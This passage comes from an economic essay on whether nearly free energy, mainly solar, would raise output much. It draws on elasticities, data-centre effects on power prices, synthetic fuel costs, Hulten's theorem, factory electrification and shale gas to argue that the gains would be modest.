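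Large customers with their own land have a better chance of getting nearly free power this way. They can buy equipment at solar-farm prices and avoid both the connection queue and the network charges. Customers who pay the most now are closest to the threshold. In Hawaii, where most electricity comes from imported oil, the average price was 35.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, so nearly free power would cost about $36 per megawatt-hour. In the more optimistic of the earlier projections, solar power with batteries and backup falls to $31 by 2036. Hawaii might still miss the threshold because land, equipment and backup fuel cost more on a remote island, but a large off-grid site there would have a much better chance than a house in Germany.

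## Will new demand use up the savings?

When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the extra demand pushes the price back up unless producers can keep pace. One of Kokotajlo's readers raised this objection to his forecast of a tenfold fall in energy prices.

### How buyers and producers respond

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites estimates of about −0.1 for American electricity in the short run, so if power gets 10% cheaper, people use only about 1% more. Over decades the response should be larger, because people have time to replace their cars, boilers and factories. If the elasticity were the same at every price, a tenfold fall in price would raise consumption by 26% at −0.1, about threefold at −0.5 and tenfold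 at −1, where customers would spend as much on electricity as before.

Producers have an elasticity too: the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the cost of producing any given amount of electricity falls by a factor of k. If s is the elasticity of supply and d is the size of the elasticity of demand, then

price falls by a factor of k^(s ÷ (s + d))

If costs fall tenfold, the price falls 6.3-fold when producers respond to price four times as strongly as buyers, 3.2-fold when both respond equally, and 1.6-fold when producers respond a quarter as strongly as buyers.

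If electricity demand grows as fast as builders can add solar farms, coal and gas plants keep running and often set the market price. Solar owners then keep much of the benefit of their lower costs. Customers get that benefit only when builders add cheap plants fast enough to displace the expensive ones.

### Light got cheap and oil didn't

Lighting is the standard example of use growing as costs fall. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, 2006) estimates that by 2000, light in the United Kingdom cost less than 1/3,000 of what it had in 1800, adjusted for inflation, and each person used about 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person roughly doubled, but incomes rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level.

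Economists call it a rebound when people take some of the saving as extra use. Fouquet and Pearson later estimated that the price elasticity of demand for light peaked at about −1.7 in the nineteenth century. At that level, people spend more on light in total when it gets cheaper. The elasticity then shrank rapidly in the twentieth century, presumably because most rooms were already bright enough.

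People ended up spending more on light, so demand did use up the savings. But light still became cheap, because gasworks, power stations and lamp factories could all expand to meet the demand.

Austin Vernon (2025), in *Expanding the Universal Marginal Energy Source*, argues that the world usually has one main source of additional energy, which tends to become expensive because use grows until supply is tight. Oil reached that point in the 1970s, and industry has since used less of it for heat and electricity. Vernon thinks solar could avoid becoming expensive in this way, because manufacturers will soon be able to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of panels a year and he sees no real constraint on making more.

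AI looks more like lighting so far. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people used AI, and some started using it for video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

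### Where demand is growing

World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, which would take consumption from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. Forecast growth for 2026 is 7% in India, 5.5% in China and about 2% in the United States and the European Union.

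Growth of 3.6% is about 1,030 terawatt-hours, and the agency expects solar output to rise by around 600 terawatt-hours a year in 2026 and 2027. With wind, hydropower and other sources included, renewables should cover about three quarters of the growth in 2026. Their share of generation should rise from 33% in 2025 to 37% in 2027. But because total generation is growing too, coal, gas and nuclear plants would together produce about 1% more in 2027 than in 2025. On these forecasts, cheap new plants are barely keeping up with growth in demand and aren't yet replacing old ones.

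The IEA names the causes of growth without giving each one's share. Other estimates fill in some of the picture, though they cover different periods and don't add up to a whole:

- *Industry* comes first in the IEA's list, and higher manufacturing activity is one of the two reasons it gives for faster growth in China.
- *Data centres* used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA expects 950 in 2030. That is about 9% of the growth in world demand over the period, using the totals in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Even then, data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity.
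- *Cooling* accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade, as Evans reports from the new outlook. Its share of electricity growth is probably smaller, because an air conditioner typically removes about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. But cooling has a large effect on the busiest hours. Last year's outlook predicted a 40% increase in peak electricity demand, mainly because of cooling, according to International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*.
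- *Electric vehicles* are harder to pin down. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year might use 2.7 megawatt-hours, so the expected increase in data-centre use would also run about 170 million cars.

Evans reports that the main scenarios in the IEA's latest long-term outlook, published in November 2026, changed little from the year before, despite the Hormuz crisis. The 2025 edition projected that electricity demand would rise by around 40% by 2035 in two scenarios and by more than 50% in another, according to Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025). Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* says the agency expects electricity use to nearly double by 2050. Governments may not push electrification much beyond these projections, since the COP31 climate talks in November failed to adopt the goal of a 35% electricity share by 2035.

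None of these scenarios covers what people would do with nearly free power. If prices fell to a tenth of their current level and the long-run price elasticity of demand were −0.5, demand would rise to about 90,000 terawatt-hours a year, three times current use. If solar output kept growing by the same amount each year as it does now, meeting the extra demand would take about a century.

### Have data centres raised electricity prices?

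New demand lowers the average price of electricity if serving it costs less than the current average. Suppose a grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours at an average of $136 each, about the US average. If it can supply a new customer with ten more for $100 each, the average falls to $133, because the new customer helps pay for existing wires and plants. If the extra power costs $170 per megawatt-hour, the average rises to $139.

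Watten and colleagues think data centres have mostly lowered household electricity prices. They estimate that from 2015 to 2024, each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced these prices by about 0.4%. For the average household, the total reduction between 2019 and 2024 was about 6%, by their estimate. Virginia fits the pattern, since its prices rose at about the average rate even though data centres use over a fifth of its electricity.

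Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make it look as if data centres lowered prices. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. The plan helps predict where data centres went, and its planners weren't considering today's electricity prices. But highways also shaped where factories and suburbs grew, which could affect electricity costs in other ways, so the researchers control for population and economic output. The link between the 1947 plan and data centres is also statistically rather weak, but a test that allows for this still rejects a price increase. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, which utilities own, so more research from outside the industry would be welcome.

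Other researchers have found broadly similar results, with exceptions. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand was associated with lower rates, and a 2026 update reached the same conclusion, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?* E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that the pattern didn't hold in the area between Illinois and New Jersey where PJM operates the grid. E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper, which found that rates rose slightly on average in some US counties after their first data centre arrived.

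The past may be a poor guide to how new demand will affect prices. US electricity use grew by only about 6% between 2019 and 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, and many grids had spare capacity. In 2025, retail prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, suggests that 2025 may have been the year when demand from data centres began to outgrow the capacity of some regional grids. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse their result.

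Developers have announced 371 data-centre projects in Texas that would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The whole United States added 21.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the decade that Watten and colleagues studied. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if all the Texan projects opened. Existing summer demand in Texas ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts, and the data centres would add 33 to 38 gigawatts at all hours.

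If the weather matched that of 2023, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, nearly a tenth of the average US household price. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Higher wholesale prices cause about two thirds of the increase, and new transmission lines cause the rest. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would drop to 0.92 cents.

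Many announced projects never open, so 38.9 gigawatts is probably too high. But the effect doesn't shrink in proportion. If only a quarter of the projects opened, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all of them did.

The two studies are compatible. Data centres can make power cheaper where the grid has spare capacity and more expensive where it doesn't, and companies are now building them much faster than before.

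### What a data centre can afford to pay

Naam's estimate of $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, including $35 billion for chips, shows why its owner cares so little about the price of power. If the chips last five years, the building and other equipment last 20, and investors want 10% a year, the costs are roughly:

| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Chips | 9.2 |
| Building and other equipment | 1.8 |
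| Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour | 0.5 |

Electricity is less than 5% of the total cost, even when staff costs are left out. Doubling its price would cost the owner another $526 million a year, as much as the chips and building cost in two and a half weeks.

An owner who can't get power will usually put off buying the chips, so the cost of waiting is lost profit. If revenue were 20% above these costs, opening a year earlier would bring in an extra $2.3 billion in profit. That would pay for power at twice the price for more than four years.

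Reliability is worth a lot too. Each 1% of the year that the data centre stands idle wastes $110 million of equipment costs, or about $12.50 for every megawatt-hour it would normally use. Using batteries to raise the reliability of solar power from 95% to 99% typically adds about $15 per megawatt-hour, but would be worth about $50 per megawatt-hour to this owner.

Some American data centre developers are building their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in use. At the recent US price of about $2,400 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would need gas plants costing $3.1 to $4.1 billion, which would add 6% to 8% to its building cost. That is affordable, but turbines are scarce, so building on-site power isn't always faster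 than waiting. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, and satellite images show that about a fifth of the US projects it tracks have started clearing land or building.

Where power is short, data centres can outbid almost anyone, and high prices will hardly reduce their use. They could also pay for new solar farms, batteries and lines that other customers wouldn't. Whether households gain or lose depends on how quickly utilities can build and whether regulators charge data centres for the costs they add.

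### Who can use power that comes and goes?

Other customers might wait for sunny hours and buy power when it is nearly free, but their equipment would still cost money while it sat idle.

Suppose an electrolyser, which produces hydrogen from water, costs its owner $100 a year for each kilowatt of power it can use (a price of $1,000 per kilowatt at a 10% annual capital charge). If it runs for 8,000 hours a year, each kilowatt uses 8 megawatt-hours, so the machine adds $12.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. If it runs for only 2,000 sunny hours, it adds $50. An owner who runs it only on free midday power therefore pays as much per megawatt-hour, including the machine, as one who buys steady power at $37.50.

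The same sum gives very different answers for other users:

| $ | Yearly capital charge per kilowatt | Added per megawatt-hour, 8,000 hours | Added per megawatt-hour, 2,000 hours | Price of steady power that free midday power only matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 11,000 | 1,375 | 5,500 | 4,125 |
| Desalination plant | 800 | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Electrolyser | 100 | 12.50 | 50 | 37.50 |
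| Electric heater with heat store | 10 | 1.25 | 5 | 3.75 |

The data centre's charge comes from the costs above. The heater's charge is an illustration that assumes simple equipment at $100 per kilowatt. The desalination figure comes from an estimate discussed below.

Even the electrolyser would often do better with steady power. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the best Chinese solar farms could already supply power with 90% reliability for $30 per megawatt-hour. Buying power at that price would cost the electrolyser's owner less overall than running it only on free midday power.

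Vernon thinks bulk uses that need cheap power will have to leave the grid. He calls the grid a "premium service" because of its connection costs, delays and delivery charges. He would connect factories directly to solar panels laid almost flat on simple racks. Under his most optimistic assumptions, such an array would cost $100 per kilowatt and produce power for about $5 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest panels in Europe cost $70 per kilowatt in early 2026, so unless panels get cheaper, only $30 per kilowatt is left for everything else.

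*Heat* seems the most promising use. An electric heater turns all its power into heat, so solar power at $10 per megawatt-hour can compete with gas at about the same price, which is what American gas has often sold for. Vernon, who runs Standard Thermal, a company developing heat stores, estimates that they could provide 20% to 35% of the world's energy use, counting industrial heat, district heating and fuel for power stations. A store that holds heat overnight can be fairly simple. Storing summer heat for winter is much harder, because the store fills and empties only once a year. To do it for $10 per megawatt-hour, at a 10% capital charge, the store would have to cost about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour of capacity, while batteries cost 1,400 times as much.

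*Desalination* would benefit from cheap steady power, but the plants cost too much to run only at midday, even though water is easy to store. In *Radical Energy Abundance*, Casey Handmer (2023) estimates that solar desalination could replace all the water California takes from the Colorado River, 5 million acre-feet a year, for $20 billion of investment. If a cubic metre takes 3.5 kilowatt-hours, a typical figure for seawater, the plants would draw about 2.5 gigawatts around the clock, and their capital charge would be about $800 a year per kilowatt. To produce the same amount of water in a quarter of the time, they would have to be four times as large, and the extra capacity would cost far more than free power could save.

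### Making fuel from sunlight

Handmer's main case is for synthetic fuel. His company, Terraform Industries, uses solar power to make natural gas from air and water. Electrolysers produce hydrogen from the water, other machines capture carbon dioxide from the air, and a reactor combines the two into methane. He argues that once solar power costs less than $10 per megawatt-hour at the panels, making hydrocarbons this way will be cheaper than drilling for them. This would matter a great deal because people still use most of their energy as fuel.

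In 2023 he expected solar to pass the $10 mark within a few years, and the cost of a solar array to fall to $30 per kilowatt within 15 years. That is less than half what the cheapest panels alone cost in Europe now. Abu Dhabi's record bid of $13.50 per megawatt-hour came fairly close to $10, but the world average for new solar farms was still $44 in 2025. Those farms include inverters and grid connections that a fuel plant could do without, so the gap to $10 would be smaller for a fuel plant.

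Cheap power won't make cheap hydrogen if the electrolyser is expensive. If solar power costs $10 per megawatt-hour and is available 2,000 hours a year, the electrolyser that costs $1,000 per kilowatt brings the total for power and equipment to $60 per megawatt-hour. If it uses 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, its hydrogen costs $3 per kilogram. A crude electrolyser that costs only $100 per kilowatt but uses 65 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would produce hydrogen for about $1. When power is this cheap, the electrolyser's price matters much more than its efficiency, so one designed for steady grid power may not suit a solar farm.

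Each megawatt-hour of synthetic gas then takes about 33 kilograms of hydrogen and 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The results below use the crude electrolyser and leave out the reactor, so they are a little too low.

| | Hydrogen, $ per megawatt-hour of gas | Carbon dioxide, $ per megawatt-hour of gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar at $10, carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Solar at $5, carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne | 21 | 9 | 30 |
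| Free solar, carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Oil at $70 a barrel costs about $41 per megawatt-hour, so Handmer's $10 threshold isn't quite low enough for synthetic gas to beat oil on these assumptions. The gas in the second row would be cheaper than oil and match his forecast of fuel at about $1 a gallon, though turning it into petrol or jet fuel would cost extra. It would still cost about three times as much as American natural gas often has. Synthetic fuel should therefore compete first where people now burn oil or imported gas.

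If fuel made with solar power does compete, it will put a floor under the price of that power. A fuel maker who can profit at $5 per megawatt-hour will buy midday power whenever it costs less. Handmer estimates that supplying the world's fuel this way would take about 400 terawatts of solar, compared with 30 for electricity. Installing that much would take 600 years at the 2025 rate. Panel production would have to grow many times over before fuel makers had all the cheap power they could use, and until then power would rarely be free for anyone else.

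Cheap electricity would make fuel cheap only if solar power cost about $5 at the panels, electrolysers were cheap enough to stand idle three quarters of the time, and carbon dioxide captured from the air cost $50 a tonne or less. Manufacturers would then have to build this equipment on a huge scale, and Vernon notes that people can take decades to learn how to use a new source of energy well. Even if the panels were free, the fuel would cost about half as much as oil does at $70 a barrel.

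## How much growth could very cheap energy bring?

The growth that cheaper energy can bring depends first on how much people spend on energy. Americans spent 5.6% of GDP on it in 2021 and 6.7% in 2022, when fuel was expensive, according to the EIA. CleanTechnica's *U.S. Inflation-Adjusted Energy Spending Increased 25% In 2021* (2023), which reprints the agency's figures, gives 4.8% for 2020. Only two years since 1970 had a lower share than 2021.

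This cost share of energy covers what final users pay for fuel and electricity. It leaves out the coal and gas that power stations burn, because the price of electricity already includes them. In the United States, the share is about 5% in a year without a fuel crisis. Electricity alone is about 1.9% of a $30 trillion economy, since the 4,178 terawatt-hours the country used in 2023 would cost about $570 billion at the 2025 average price of $136 per megawatt-hour.

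### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the American economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for how progress in one industry affects the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, restate it, and for small changes it amounts to this:

percentage rise in total output = (the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage rise in the industry's productivity

If energy costs 5% of GDP and producers learn to supply it 10% more cheaply, output rises by about 0.5%.

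Nothing else matters, even though every factory and shop needs energy, because firms already buy energy up to the point where another dollar of it adds about a dollar of output. When energy gets slightly cheaper, they save money on what they were already buying. They also buy a little more, but those extra units are worth barely more than they cost, so they add almost nothing to the gain. The rule assumes an efficient economy, in which competition has already pushed firms to take the obvious opportunities.

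### A tenfold fall in price

A 90% fall in price isn't a small change, so the result depends on how people respond. There are two convenient cases.

Suppose first that energy can easily replace other inputs, and people use so much more of it that its share of spending stays at 5%. Each 1% fall in price then adds about 0.05% to output, however cheap energy already is. A tenfold fall in price raises output by about 12% (10^0.05 ≈ 1.122).

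If nothing else changed and people used energy exactly as before, they would save 90% of what they spent on it, which is 4.5% of output.

Spread over fifteen years, a 12% gain adds just under 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, and a 4.5% gain adds about 0.3. Growth returns to its old rate once energy stops getting cheaper, though the economy stays larger.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how much more energy firms use, relative to other inputs, when energy's relative price falls by 1%. If σ is the same at every price, a tenfold fall multiplies output by

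1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1^(1 − σ))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Rise in output | Added growth over 15 years, points a year | Energy use multiplies by | Energy's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.8 | 10 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 1.4 | 29 | 14% |
| 2 | 45% | 2.5 | 69 | 34% |

(The first row gives slightly more than 4.5% because people use the savings to produce more of everything, including energy. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the constant-share case.)

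So 12% is an upper bound only if energy's share of spending doesn't rise. For the gain to exceed 12%, as in the last two rows, energy would have to become ten times cheaper and still take up a seventh or a third of all spending, and producers would have to expand supply by at least 25% a year for fifteen years. The earlier estimates of the long-run elasticity of demand, around −0.5, point to the second row and a gain of about 7%.

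These figures leave out investment. A more productive economy can add more machines and buildings, which raise output further. If capital earns a third of all income and grows in line with output, the final gain is about one and a half times as large, so 7% becomes 11% and 12% becomes 19%. Much of the extra gain would come after the fifteen years.

They also assume that petrol and heating fuel get ten times cheaper along with electricity. Under the fastest cost declines considered earlier, solar power with batteries and backup becomes $53 per megawatt-hour cheaper by 2036. If American customers received the full saving, the average electricity price would fall by 39%. Electricity spending is 1.9% of GDP, so the saving would be worth about 0.7% of output after ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

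By this arithmetic, Kokotajlo's 2021 list was consistent in pairing energy ten times cheaper with world output less than doubling by 2040.

### Why expensive energy hurts more than cheap energy helps

Hulten's rule breaks down for large changes in productivity because they change an industry's share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with American electricity producers. By their figures, each has sales worth roughly 4% of GDP. A collapse in productivity would do more harm in electricity, because few firms can operate without power, while shoppers can go to other shops. Hulten's rule implies that the harm would be equal. As power becomes scarce, its price rises faster than its use falls, so it takes up a growing share of spending and each further loss does more damage than the one before.

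The oil crises of the 1970s illustrate the size of the effect. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production ended up 13% below its previous trend. Multiplying that by the 1972 share of 1.8% gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Multiplying it by 4.7%, the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, gives 0.61%. The 13% is debatable, but the ratio between the two estimates doesn't depend on it.

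As energy gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, so each further fall in price adds less to output. In the table's second row, where σ is 0.5, a tenfold fall in price raises output by 7%, while a tenfold rise would cut it by 19%. If people couldn't change how they use energy at all, the gain would be 5% and the loss 31%.

Returns also diminish quickly. At the same σ, a second tenfold fall would add only another 2% to output, and free energy would leave output just 11% higher than today, so making energy "too cheap to meter" would not bring much more growth than making it cheap.

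Baqaee and Farhi found a similar asymmetry when they simulated productivity shocks in 88 American industries. A large loss in oil and gas did more damage than the same loss in retail, although the two industries had similar sales. They also cite earlier evidence that rises in the oil price affect the economy much more than falls. Their simulations cover periods of one and four years, over which firms have few alternatives. Over fifteen years, people can replace furnaces and cars, so the asymmetry should be weaker.

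### Does energy matter more than its cost share?

Some researchers think this approach badly underestimates energy's role in growth. Robert Ayres, a physicist turned economist, and Benjamin Warr argued in *Accounting for Growth* (2005) that an economy is driven by "useful work", which is the energy people use multiplied by the efficiency with which engines, furnaces and other machines convert it. Standard models attribute much of American growth to technical progress, which economists measure as the growth that capital and labour can't account for. When Ayres and Warr added useful work as a third input, their model reproduced US growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s and left almost none of it unexplained.

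In models of this kind, a 1% increase in energy or useful work can raise output several times as much as energy's share of costs would imply, sometimes by around 0.5%. If the true figure were 0.5%, tripling energy use would raise output by 73%.

If energy costs 5% of output but contributes half of it, the last dollar spent on energy adds about ten dollars of output, and it is difficult to explain why firms don't already buy more. A factory owner who noticed this would use far more energy, and so would every competitor, until the extra gain disappeared. Supporters reply that owners can't do this freely, because a machine needs a fixed amount of power and running more machines takes more buildings and workers. That is true in any given year, but it is harder to believe that owners would pass up a tenfold return for a century.

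The statistical evidence has problems too. Output, capital and useful work rose together for most of the twentieth century, so many formulas can fit the data. Useful work also includes the efficiency of machines, which is a form of technical progress, so Ayres and Warr moved much of the unexplained progress into one of their inputs. A good fit therefore doesn't show that more energy would have caused the same growth. Growth also raises energy use, because richer people buy more heating, travel and appliances.

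Researchers have tried to tell whether energy use drives growth or growth drives energy use by testing whether changes in one help predict later changes in the other. Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern reviewed dozens of these tests in *Is There Really Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?* (2014). After allowing for publication bias and for models with too many variables for the data, they found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole. The one robust result was that output helped predict energy use in studies that accounted for energy prices. Prediction isn't the same as causation, but these tests were the main statistical support for the idea that energy drives growth.

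In *The Role of Energy in Economic Growth* (2011), the energy economist Stern concludes that energy limits growth strongly when it is scarce and much less when it is abundant. He and the economic historian Astrid Kander found this pattern in Sweden, where growing energy supplies explained a lot of growth in the nineteenth century and less after the 1950s. Stern reaches this conclusion even though he thinks his profession neglects energy. *Clean Growth* (Arkolakis and Walsh, 2024) quotes his complaint that mainstream growth models "disregard energy or other resources".

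Stern's conclusion and Baqaee and Farhi's both imply that a country could lose a great deal from an energy shortage but gain only modestly from a surplus. As Ayres and Warr point out, an economy can't run without energy. But it can't run without water either, and few people expect cheaper tap water to transform a rich country.

### What happens in models of cheap solar power

Arkolakis and Walsh (2024), in *The Economic Impacts of Clean Power*, estimate directly how cheap solar would affect American wages. They start with the cost of a solar farm with eight hours of battery storage, which they expect to fall from $2,145 per kilowatt in 2024 to $570 in 2040. That cost sets a ceiling on wholesale prices, because developers would build more solar wherever the price stayed above it. By 2040 the ceiling ranges from about $20 per megawatt-hour in sunny, empty areas to over $35 in dense cities.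 Wholesale prices fall by 20% to 80%, depending on the place.

The second step turns cheaper power into higher wages. When electricity gets cheaper, firms make more profit, so they expand and new ones open. They compete for workers until higher wages have used up the extra profit. For a given industry,

rise in wages ≈ (spending on electricity ÷ spending on labour) × fall in the electricity price

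The ratio is 0.88 for aluminium smelting and 0.49 for cement, but far lower for most services. Applying such ratios to the mix of jobs in each county gives an average wage gain of 1.8% by 2040. The gain rises to 2.6% once people spend their higher incomes and demand grows, which is about 0.16 percentage points a year over sixteen years.

Rural counties tend to gain most because more of their people work in manufacturing, mining and farming. Counties with fewer than 10,000 people are about twice as sensitive to the price of electricity as big cities. Places also gain more if they are sunny or if their electricity is expensive now. Wages rise by nearly 4% in San Bernardino in California, Salt Lake City and Harris County in Texas, even though these are large urban areas.

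Better power lines could spread the benefit. If every county could buy power at Arizona's $17 per megawatt-hour, the direct gain would rise from 1.8% to 2.7%, adding $245 billion a year. Arkolakis and Walsh doubt that such a grid is technically feasible. A smaller grid expansion that kept prices below $25 everywhere would raise the gain only to 2.2%.

There are good reasons to expect less. Mehrotra (2024), discussing the paper in *The Economic Impacts of Clean Power*, thinks prices will fall less, and questions the paper's technology costs and its neglect of system costs. At the US benchmark prices for 2025 given earlier, a solar farm with eight hours of storage costs about $3,400 per kilowatt, far above the $2,145 starting point. That cost would have to fall by about 11% a year to reach $570 by 2040.

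The 1.8% figure also depends on retail prices falling by the same percentage as wholesale prices, which Arkolakis and Walsh consider unlikely. If only the 62% of the bill that pays for generation gets cheaper, the direct gain drops to about 1.1%, though it would be higher in heavy industry. But the gain would be larger if cheap power led people to spend a bigger share of their money on electricity.

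Their other model, in *Clean Growth*, covers the whole world and includes trade, the power grid and the fall in solar costs as people build more. In the main scenario, electricity prices fall by more than half by 2040 and people can afford 4.6% more on average than in 2021, or about 0.24 percentage points a year. The long-run gain is 7.3%. Countries with plenty of sun or wind, or expensive power today, tend to gain most. Australia, Russia, Canada and Norway lose because they earn less from exporting fossil fuels.

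Arkolakis and Walsh describe these results as an illustration rather than a forecast. Their main scenario requires no batteries. When they require storage, renewables spread more slowly and supply about half of the world's electricity in 2040 instead of over 70%.

### Could cheap energy raise the growth rate itself?

So far, cheap energy has made the economy larger without permanently raising its growth rate. Arkolakis and Walsh also suggest that it could raise the long-run growth rate by freeing researchers to work on other things.

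After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, American firms worked hard to save energy. Output per unit of energy has roughly tripled since 1970, after decades with little change. Engineers who designed more efficient engines and refrigerators had less time for other inventions, so this work may have slowed progress elsewhere.

In their model, the economy has a fixed amount of research to divide between saving energy and improving everything else. If energy comes from a finite stock of fuel, its use has to shrink over time, so researchers must keep improving energy efficiency. That is no longer necessary with solar power, because the stock of panels, like that of other machines, can grow as fast as output. In the long run, all research then goes into improving everything else.

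Arkolakis and Walsh use earlier estimates of how research effort turns into progress to calculate that productivity growth could rise from 1% a year to between 1.2% and 1.4%. Output per worker would be 5% to 10.5% higher by 2040, more than double the gain from cheaper electricity. This result is more speculative, as they acknowledge.

The main problem is that the calculation for 2040 starts the extra growth now, while people still get most of their energy from fossil fuels. The higher growth rate applies to a world that has finished replacing them. Researchers who improve engines or insulation also can't switch immediately to medicine or software, and some would keep working on efficiency. Makers of AI chips, for instance, want more computing from a limited power connection even where electricity is cheap.

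The effect arises because people can build more solar panels instead of using up a fixed stock of fuel. In the model, it would appear even if solar power cost as much as power does today, so it has little to do with energy being nearly free.

### Electric motors took forty years

Factory electrification is probably the best historical argument against relying on cost shares. Power was a small part of most factories' costs, yet electric motors eventually changed how people made almost everything.

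The gains from electricity took decades to arrive. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors provided only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed half around 1919 and reached about 80% by 1929. The economic historian Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity.

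Older factories had one big steam engine that turned all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and saved a little fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build one-story factories with better light, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most owners waited to make this change until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

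American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, about 5 percentage points faster than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. If manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, that half would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to national growth, close to the 0.8 in the constant-share case.

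Most of the gains from electrifying factories came from the flexibility of electric motors, which today's factories already have. Optimists can fairly say that nobody in 1890 could have predicted those gains by looking at what factories spent on coal, and nearly free energy might also lead people to invent things that no model includes. But even with the large advantage that electric motors offered, owners needed decades to rebuild their factories. A comparable change starting with cheap power in the early 2030s would have hardly begun to affect national growth by 2036.

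### Cheap gas in the United States

The shale boom is a more recent test, and it happened quickly. From the mid-2000s, American companies learned to extract gas by drilling sideways through shale and fracturing the rock. Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg estimated in *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas* (2015) that by 2013 this had made gas 47% cheaper than it would otherwise have been.

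American gas consumers gained about $74 billion a year. Producers lost $26 billion because they sold their gas for less, so the net gain was $48 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP, before environmental costs. Hulten's rule would have given a reasonable forecast. The gas Americans used in 2007 cost about 1% of GDP at wellhead prices, so a 47% fall in price should save consumers around 0.5% of GDP, close to the 0.4% they gained.

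The effects near the wells were much larger. In *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks* (2017), James Feyrer, Erin Mansur and Bruce Sacerdote found that each extra million dollars of oil and gas production brought $80,000 in wages to the county where it took place, and $257,000 within 100 miles. They estimated that the drilling boom created up to 640,000 jobs, assuming it didn't draw workers away from other industries.

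These local gains came mainly from producing energy rather than using it. Drilling needs crews, trucks and pipes, and landowners earn royalties. A solar farm also brings construction work and rent, but it needs few people once it opens, and automation would reduce even the construction jobs.

Cheap gas did help some energy users. Rabah Arezki, Thiemo Fetzer and Frank Pisch estimated in 2017 that it had raised American manufacturing exports by about 10%, with larger effects in industries that use a lot of energy. American manufacturers gained partly because gas was more expensive elsewhere, since it costs a lot to ship overseas. Solar panels are easy to ship, so solar power could get cheap in many countries at once, and each country would then gain less of an advantage over its competitors.

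### Where the gains would be largest

Poor countries with unreliable power have the most to gain. A factory that loses grid power for hours a day often runs a diesel generator, which might burn 0.3 litres for each kilowatt-hour. At $1 a litre, the fuel alone costs $300 per megawatt-hour. Ember's sunny-city design would supply power for about $93 at world average equipment prices, even with interest at 10%. This factory could cut its power costs by two thirds with today's technology.

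Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell measured what shortages cost Indian factories in *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (2016). They used changes in the water available for hydropower to separate the effect of shortages from other problems. At the average reported level of shortages, a typical factory lost 5% to 10% of its revenue. Its productivity fell much less, because it could store most of its materials until the power came back. Small factories suffered more, since generators are relatively expensive for them.

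Unreliable power may do more economic damage over a longer period, because it also discourages people from opening factories. In *Electricity and Firm Productivity* (2023), Stephie Fried and David Lagakos modelled this for several African countries and found that ending power cuts would bring gains many times larger in the long run than in the short run.

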